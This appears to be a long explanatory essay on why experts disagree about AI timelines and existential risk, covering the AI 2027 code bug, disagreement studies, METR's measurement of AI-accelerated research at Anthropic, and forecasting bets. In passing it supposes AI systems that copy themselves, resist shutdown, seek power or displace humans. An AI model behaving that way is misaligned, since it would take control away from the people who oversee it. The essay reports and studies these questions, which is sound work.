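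titotal found the problem by running the simulation into the past, which the forecasters had not done. For 2022 it gave a speed of about 0.6. AI tools would then have slowed research down, but Jurkovic had written that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster. If you keep dividing 1.1 by the same factor, you eventually get a number below 1. If you divide only the extra 0.1, it shrinks towards zero and the multiplier never falls below 1. A reader of the critique suggested this repair without knowing that it was what Lifland had intended.

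titotal thought the equation itself was unjustified, while Lifland called the problem a bug, meaning that the code did not do what he wanted. The original write-up was too vague to settle which it was. The code did store the multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which supports Lifland's account. A referee would not have to decide, however, because the simulation contradicted the forecasters' own estimate of the past on either account.

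Hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario's text before publication, but this fault was in the code. Correcting it alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

The forecasters also calculated the combined effect of their changes in response to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the median in the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift reflects improvements to the model and a few small changes that the forecasters thought of themselves, as well as corrections of demonstrable errors.

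### A graph from somewhere else

The AI 2027 website showed a curve of time horizons that passed through past AI models and reached a superhuman coder in 2027. As new models came out, Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of the graph with the new results added. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo said it was too early to tell but that the new data fitted.

titotal could find no trace of the curve in the published code. Its caption also gave the wrong number, since each doubling was supposed to get 15% easier and the model used 10%. Lifland explained that the curve was a simplified illustration, with 15% as a crude allowance for AI's help with research. When he compared it with real runs of the simulation, he agreed that it did not represent them.

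The forecasters later discovered that the graph did not match its caption. The code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number (100 becomes 10,000), so the adjustment rarely applied.

A new model that falls on this curve does not confirm the simulation, because the simulation did not produce the curve. This objection to the graph was correct, but correcting the graph did not help the case for later dates. The forecasters point out that a typical run of the simulation had lower horizons for 2025 than the graph did. If they had plotted the real forecast, the new models would have been ahead of it, which would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date.

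### The charge that titotal withdrew

The more complicated method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has also tested people. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores so far and concluded that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal read the code and found that it never used this result. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

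titotal at first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the document, on the ground that the write-up did not mention these ranges. But they were there, in a table in the section on RE-Bench. titotal had looked in a later summary, and apologised when the forecasters pointed out the mistake. This accusation was as checkable as the others, and anyone who opened the write-up would have reached the same verdict.

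The remaining, milder complaint was that readers would assume the simulation used the fitted curve. The forecasters agreed that the text could have been clearer and added a sentence saying that the curve had informed the dates but did not determine them. They deny that the original text implied otherwise, since two forecasters could not have had different dates if both dates had come from one curve. A referee can check what the text said, but not how a typical reader would have understood it.

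The forecasters and titotal also disagreed about how to fit the curve. An S-shaped curve levels off at some maximum, and the forecasters had assumed a maximum score of about 2. When titotal let the computer choose the maximum, the result was about 0.5, which AI had nearly reached already, though titotal didn't believe this result either. The forecasters answered that existing solutions to the tasks score 1, so a maximum of about 0.5 must be wrong. That rules out the computer's answer, but the assumption of 2 is still an estimate. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach the score of 1.5 that the method requires.

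### The curve that both sides still dispute

The forecasters kept the superexponential curve after these corrections. In December 2025 they wrote that their reasoning about it had been underdeveloped when they published, and that they should have given it more than the original 45%.

The forecasters originally argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. On their curve, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. About five doublings separate a day from a month, so the later step takes 0.9⁵, or 59%, as long as the earlier one. titotal describes this as 60% easier, but it is about 40% easier. titotal also doubts that the argument applies to AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

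The forecasters now rely more on another argument. If an AI system were better than people at programming tasks of every length, its time horizon, measured against people, would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives on some definite date, growth must have become faster than exponential before then.

This argument is valid, but its premises are open to dispute. Measured horizons depend on a system's success rate, and if that rate kept falling as tasks got longer, even a superhuman system might have a finite horizon. *Timelines Forecast* originally mentioned this problem and left the argument's weight uncertain. titotal also finds an infinite horizon unreasonable, given how much a person could do in an unimaginably long time. The forecasters reply that the AI only has to match people on tasks that people can do, however long those take.

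The argument doesn't establish the model's curve, even if we grant its premises. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, and nothing in the argument implies that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Lifland tested the curve's shape against his intuitions by estimating how difficult various doublings would be before he worked out what his answers implied. By those estimates, the curve speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He and his colleagues looked for a better curve that was equally simple but didn't find one.

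In 2025, METR's measurements were not enough to show which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 available data points, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than an exponential. The curves fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. With other assumptions about which data to trust, titotal drew curves that predicted superhuman coders in less than a year, never, or at various times in between. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

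Newer measurements have not settled the dispute. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test had few tasks long enough to tell the strongest models apart. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth is already superexponential for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because a system that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep going indefinitely. It is unclear whether this extends to other work.

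In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that people still strongly disagreed about the curve and that this could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two methods that depend less on the curve, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring about the dates but does not establish which curve is right.

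Rejecting the disputed premise that growth is superexponential would weaken the case for an early date but not eliminate it. In his first reply to titotal, Lifland wrote that the updated versions of his two methods gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He added that someone who was sure growth was not superexponential, but accepted everything else, would get a significantly lower figure that was still above 10%.

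### Whether to use such a model at all

titotal's broadest objection is that people should not base life decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a good match with past data, and that this one has neither. The forecasters answer that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school pays the cost now and gets the benefit over a career, so ignoring the possibility of advanced AI amounts to assuming that it is far off. Mowshowitz takes their side, and thinks titotal is holding a forecast to the standards of physics.

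Both titotal and Lifland recommend plans that would work under great uncertainty. But titotal concludes that precise yearly forecasts mostly make people overconfident, while Lifland concludes that one can't plan for uncertainty without some idea of the probabilities. Reading the code will not settle whether people who use models of this kind make better decisions, but a study could test it. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

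### Paying for errors, and what happened to the forecast

The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They promised titotal's payment in their first reply, which listed three mistakes: the graph, the argument about release delays, and an inconsistency between the RE-Bench dates and the trend in time horizons. At the advertised rate of $100 an error, three mistakes would have earned $300.

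The speed-up bug was not on the list. The forecasters wrote that they had not had time to look closely at that part of the critique, and that the speed-up seemed reasonable. They also doubted that the critique would move their median much, though Lifland later added a note saying it might. They were unusually willing to pay a critic, but they agreed on a sum before they recognised the most consequential error. Even when an objection can be checked, months can pass before anyone with authority to pay for it does so.

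Fixing a checkable error can therefore change a forecast a lot without settling the premise behind it. Here, the fix even made the disputed premise look better. The superexponential curve had matched past time horizons poorly, which was one of titotal's arguments against it. After the bug was fixed, it matched them well, and the exponential curve did worse on the earliest models. The forecasters admit that the good match was largely luck, since they had not tested it before publishing.

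AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would help less with research before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. His median moved earlier even though Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had been only about 65% as fast as predicted.

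Then in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by that date below 4%. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The bug had made the assumed speed-up larger than the forecasters intended, but the more careful model that replaced theirs gave too little weight to the speed-up that occurred.

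## Which premises do informed people disagree about?

After the *AI 2027* forecasters corrected their code, they and their critic still disagreed about a growth curve, and no existing measurement could settle the disagreement. Two studies help show whether disputes over AI risk usually depend on premises like that one. One used language models to compare the arguments of podcast guests, and the other had believers and sceptics work together for eight weeks.

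### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) takes its arguments from nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's interviews with researchers, executives and writers typically last two or three hours. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then rewrote the summary as conclusions with the premises behind them. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and determined the final version.

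This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 76% rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions (one kind of conceptual premise), and evaluations, which include standards of evidence as well as moral judgements.

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing pairs in which both came from the same person. The models then classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions at once, and labeled 7,526 pairs (82%) as incompatible.

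In each of these pairs, the models identified the premises that conflicted and labeled a conflict a root if it did not depend on any of the others. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people can manage the catastrophic risks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models identified seven conflicts between their arguments, three of which were roots. One root was whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and the four conflicts that were not roots all depended on it. The other two roots were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance.

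| Type of premise | Example from a guest | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal claim | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluation | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
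| Definition | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Facts are the most common type of premise, but each side mostly accepts the facts the other cites. Koçak and colleagues write that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts". That is a little too strong for existential risk, where the models classified almost one in five root disagreements as factual. But some of these, such as the dispute over countermeasures, can't be settled by looking up facts. A referee could check the history of countermeasures, but LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether it applies to superintelligence.

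These arguments may contain more checkable errors than the study found. The study did not test whether the factual premises were true, so it would miss a false statement that both sides believed. It also assumed that each guest meant to argue coherently, so where an argument had a gap, the models filled it with an unstated premise, which removed a fault that a critic might want to point out.

The five types also don't include objections to an argument's logic. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that the case for AI risk contradicts itself because it imagines systems that can destroy the world yet follow rules blindly. A logician could assess this objection once somebody had written out the argument Andreessen had in mind, but the models recorded it as a causal disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

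People checked only part of the models' work. Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. But the models had written those summaries, and the students did not check the comparisons between guests, on which the percentages depend. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time.

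The 7,526 pairs represent far fewer independent disagreements, because each conclusion appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and still found that causal claims and forecasts were clearly over-represented. The results describe what guests said on one podcast that leans toward science, and the reasons guests gave may not be the ones that persuaded them.

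### Eight weeks of argument

Podcast guests rarely get to answer one another. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It had 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed:

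- Eleven sceptics, each of whom had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in a relevant field.
- Eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

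The participants read background material, debated online and discussed the question in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to recent AI progress, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

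This result is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could list the other's main arguments in roughly the terms the other used. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) pointed out one notable omission. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' version of that list left out. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith and Cappelen used these same two ways of dividing up the future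 to compute their probabilities.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations, so they would become more worried if the answer was yes, while the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

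That figure is small partly for a mathematical reason. Your present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates you expect to have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you put the risk at 25% and see a 20% chance of news that would lower your estimate to 6.2%, then not getting that news has to raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Likewise, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. So a surprising discovery could still change minds a great deal, even though neither side expects the average question to change their estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask how people would react to several surprises together.

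Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. That question covered a wider range of outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being.

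These forecasts reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. One commenter suggested that the groups differ over theory because of the positions they hold, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

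Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as independent evidence that disputes over AI risk are not mainly moral. It is strong evidence that forecasts and causal claims matter, but weaker evidence about values, because the main question was how likely a defined event was. Someone who would welcome human extinction and someone who dreads it could have given the same answer.

### Why a third party cannot settle these premises

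Informed people disagree about whether AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and each side can support its view with history. Most social change has been slow, and large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. A referee can check both statements, but neither shows which precedent AI will resemble. Judging the forecasters by their results doesn't help much either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one where feedback on accuracy is slow and early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

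LeCun's claim that people can use good AI systems against rogue ones is causal. Researchers usually test causal claims by comparing many cases with and without the supposed cause. They could do this today by having one model guard against another but, as with the agent that ran to the coin's old position, the result would not settle what far more capable systems would do. Researchers also could not run repeated trials on those systems if a single failure would kill everyone.

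Even evidence from more advanced systems might not resolve the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking people how they would react if an AI resisted being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the definition.

Yampolskiy's argument contains the conceptual premise that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like building a perpetual safety machine. Control would then require a guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong. No engineer can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but most people would say flying is safe. If "control" means this kind of safety, Yampolskiy could be right that no guarantee is possible and LeCun could still be right that the risks are manageable. Yampolskiy can reply that humanity would not survive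 the first failure, which is a reason to demand a stricter standard. A referee can point out the two meanings, but no observation shows which standard people ought to apply. The models traced most of this disagreement to a forecast, so the 4% in the table may understate how often people disagree about concepts.

Disagreements about values are just as hard to settle. One guest on the podcast thought extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a pathogen, because AI might go on to do something interesting. Others argued that a world without conscious minds would have no value. We can check whether each view is consistent and survey how many people hold it, but neither would show which view is right. Even someone who accepts that only consciousness matters would need to know whether the surviving machines were conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

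### Can experts still judge these premises?

One could object that this asks too much of a judge. Doctors and investors assess uncertain causes and outcomes every day, and some do it better than others. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) found that on some kinds of question, even experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Those forecasts were much less accurate than forecasts for two years or less, though, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage to begin with.

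The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested whether skill at short-term forecasting identifies the people to trust about existential risk. In 2022 it held a tournament with 169 participants, some of whom it later recruited as the sceptics for the collaboration. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

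Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. This was a limited test, because many of the questions were about energy or weapons, and someone can be good at predicting AI without being good at predicting the price of hydrogen. For now, though, the experts' better guess about the Olympiad result doesn't show that their high estimates of the risk are more accurate than the sceptics' low ones.

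A single probability can also hide how little an expert knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. You know that one face has a star, and three others might. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, you could reasonably say 1/6, since you know of only one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you could say 4/6, counting the three possible ones. CSET recommends reporting both kinds of number, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Otherwise, two experts who know the same things might appear to disagree.

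Expert judgement is still useful for decisions that can't wait. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so a government setting a budget has good reason to consult many forecasters rather than one. Experts can also say that one argument for a premise is better than another, or that an estimate ignores relevant evidence, and a prize panel relies on such judgements.

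A panel's verdict would still depend on who sat on it. If the eleven sceptics judged an argument that the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is below 1%, most would already have agreed with its conclusion. After hearing the sceptics' best arguments for eight weeks, the concerned participants still had a median estimate of 20%.

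## Can a disputed premise be turned into something checkable?

People who disagree about a premise often look for a narrower question that can be answered, as the sceptics and the concerned group did during their eight weeks together. They can measure something today, or write down a dated prediction and bet on it. If the answer won't be known in time, they can pay forecasters according to how well they predict one another's forecasts. Any of these methods can give a clear answer, but sometimes to a different question from the one people disagreed about.

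### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* relies on the premise that AI will greatly speed up AI research. That was a forecast in April 2025, but it has since been partly measured. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. An index based on the models' scores in many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

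The figure depends on choices that another analyst might make differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to work with less clear answers.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. In the economists' terms, the evidence was observable to Anthropic and METR but not verifiable.

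Redactions can also hide errors. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Raising this objection took only a little arithmetic, but it required access to the private version.

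Anthropic has published figures of its own, which are easier to quote than to interpret:

- **Code.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the figure would imply if each line were as useful as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, the same formula gives only 1.7.
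- **Staff opinion.** In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at judging this. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers took longer when they could use AI.
- **Work that AI leads.** Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, had Claude investigate how people and AI had done them, and had a separate copy of Claude rate how much of the work was automated. It found no task type that AI did entirely on its own.

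Even if everyone accepted that progress had doubled in speed, they could still disagree about why. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the explanation. But companies also need computing power to try out ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add more of it as its researchers got faster. Tadepalli calculates that AI itself accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

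In one of the models Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes the researchers four times as productive, progress would be 2.1 times as fast with the same computers, and four times as fast with four times as many computers. Suppose the company bought the extra computers only because AI had made them worth buying. Whether AI caused the further increase from 2.1 to 4 times depends partly on what "due to AI" means, and more data would not settle that.

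### What a doubling leaves open

The measurement covers one year at one company, and the argument for an early superintelligence depends on the speed-up continuing to grow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it might. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour matters about as much as computing power for experiments, it must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because new ideas take more work to find once the easiest are gone. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

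Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and the premise of compounding is a forecast. It could be wrong if ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Most of the case for catastrophe depends on other premises. In Thorstad's reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument, fast research bears mainly on Possibility, the premise that powerful AI agents will be feasible. Someone can accept every number in METR's assessment and still deny that those agents will be hard to align or will seek power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold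 for automated research, but still agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Grading dated predictions

Forecasters can also commit to predictions that can be checked long before the catastrophe would happen. *AI 2027* made many of these, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the ones about 2025. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning the same pace.

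| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A central run of the model behind the scenario | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

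A reader can look up most of these outcomes, but the overall grade of about 65% also depends on how they are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining the categories, to keep computing power from dominating. If they had counted every prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The result for the time horizon also depends on what it is compared with. It was slightly ahead of the model's central run but had moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph on the scenario's website.

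Predictions without numbers were harder to grade. The scenario predicted that AI would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user deliberately prompted them. In 2025 a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a potential counterexample but did not decide whether it was one. One reader complained that the scenario predicted "frequently" updated models without defining the word.

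In February, they also graded AI's contribution to research as behind the scenario's pace, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. This was the question that mattered most to the scenario's plot. AI Futures Project suggested in a reply that the grade was arguably too harsh, since AI's help had grown a lot during the year. In November, Mowshowitz judged METR's finding on the same question to be several months ahead of the scenario.

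These grades are useful evidence about dates. The forecasters calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. But someone who expects AI to remain safely under human control could have made all the same predictions about 2025.

### A bet that anyone can look up

In a bet, both sides have to agree on the terms before they know the result. In 2025 Marcus, a trader, and Remmelt, who campaigns against AI companies, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Marcus would pay $25,000 if it did, and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't. The bet favoured Remmelt if the chance of a crash was above 5/(5 + 25), or one in six. Remmelt put the chance at about a quarter and Marcus at about 4%, so both expected to make money.

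"Crash" is vague, so they chose three criteria based on the revenue of OpenAI, of Anthropic and of Nvidia's data-centre business. At least two had to be met. These revenues appear in public reports, so a referee could judge the outcome without an opinion about the future of AI.

In early 2026 a reader added up the reported revenues and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned so much that Remmelt would lose his bet on a crash even if they earned nothing for the rest of the year. Marcus agreed and asked for the money. But Remmelt had thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while customers largely kept paying for their subscriptions. Because the criteria measured revenue, they could have missed the crash he expected.

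### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist can't collect on an ordinary bet that AI will kill everyone, because if they are right, nobody will be left to pay them. Instead, the optimist can pay first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity has survived to the deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind, and *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes another.

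In a bet with Greg Colbourn, Vasco Grilo, who puts the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Settling the bet only requires checking whether Colbourn or an heir is alive and looking up a price index.

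To find the probability of catastrophe at which such a bet is fair, write X for the sum paid now, Y for the repayment, T for the number of years and r for the annual return, after inflation, that the optimist could earn elsewhere. By the deadline, X would have grown to X(1 + r)^T. If p is the probability of catastrophe and the pessimist never defaults, the optimist receives Y with probability 1 − p, which is worth (1 − p)Y on average. The optimist breaks even when

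(1 − p)Y = X(1 + r)^T, so p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y.

Grilo assumed an annual return of 5%, the long-run average for global stocks. Since 1.05^3.67 is about 1.20, the break-even probability is 1 − (10,000 × 1.20)/20,000, or 40%. On these assumptions, Grilo gains if the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2027 is below 40%, and Colbourn gains if it is above.

The possibility of default changes the level of risk at which Grilo would break even. If Colbourn had only a 90% chance of paying up in a world that survived, that level would be 34%. A pessimist who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Requiring collateral would help, but it defeats the purpose of the bet, since a pessimist who has to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000 could have spent their own money instead. One commenter had also heard that a court would not enforce a bet secured on a house.

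We can also infer less about people's beliefs from the price than the formula suggests. The formula treats €10,000 today as worth the same to the optimist whether or not the world survives, which is reasonable for someone who would otherwise have spent it now. But an optimist who would have left it in the stock market until 2028 should accept the bet at nearly any value of p, because it pays better than stocks if people survive, and in a catastrophe they would have lost the money anyway.

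For Colbourn, on the other side of the bet, doubling the debt in 3.67 years means paying almost 21% a year above inflation. Several commenters told him that a loan would be better. He replied that he had no stable income and could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at around 10%, a rate that might change. But his main reason for betting was to signal how seriously he takes the danger. Someone might accept a losing bet for that kind of publicity, so we can't infer from the terms how likely Colbourn thinks the danger is.

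### Paying when no answer will arrive

Some mechanisms pay people for judgements that nobody will ever verify. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described one called peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their answer predicts somebody else's.

Suppose Ann and Bob independently review an argument, and each must report whether it is "flawed" or "sound". Everyone agrees beforehand that half of such arguments are flawed, and that a reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time.

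1. Ann reads the argument and thinks it is flawed. There is now an 80% chance that it really is.
2. The chance that Bob also thinks so is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.
3. Ann submits her report. The mechanism treats "flawed" as a prediction that Bob will say "flawed" with 68% probability, and "sound" as a prediction that he will say so with 32% probability.
4. Bob reports, and Ann receives $100 × (1 − (1 − q)²), where q is the probability that her prediction gave to what Bob actually said. This comes to about $90 if they agree and $54 if they don't.

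If Bob is honest, Ann can expect about $78 for telling the truth and $65 for lying, even if nobody knows whether the argument was flawed.

But Ann and Bob can earn more without reading the argument. If both always say "sound", they agree every time and get $90 each. Later versions ask about many arguments and deduct the agreement expected between reports on different arguments, so a reviewer who always gives the same answer earns nothing.

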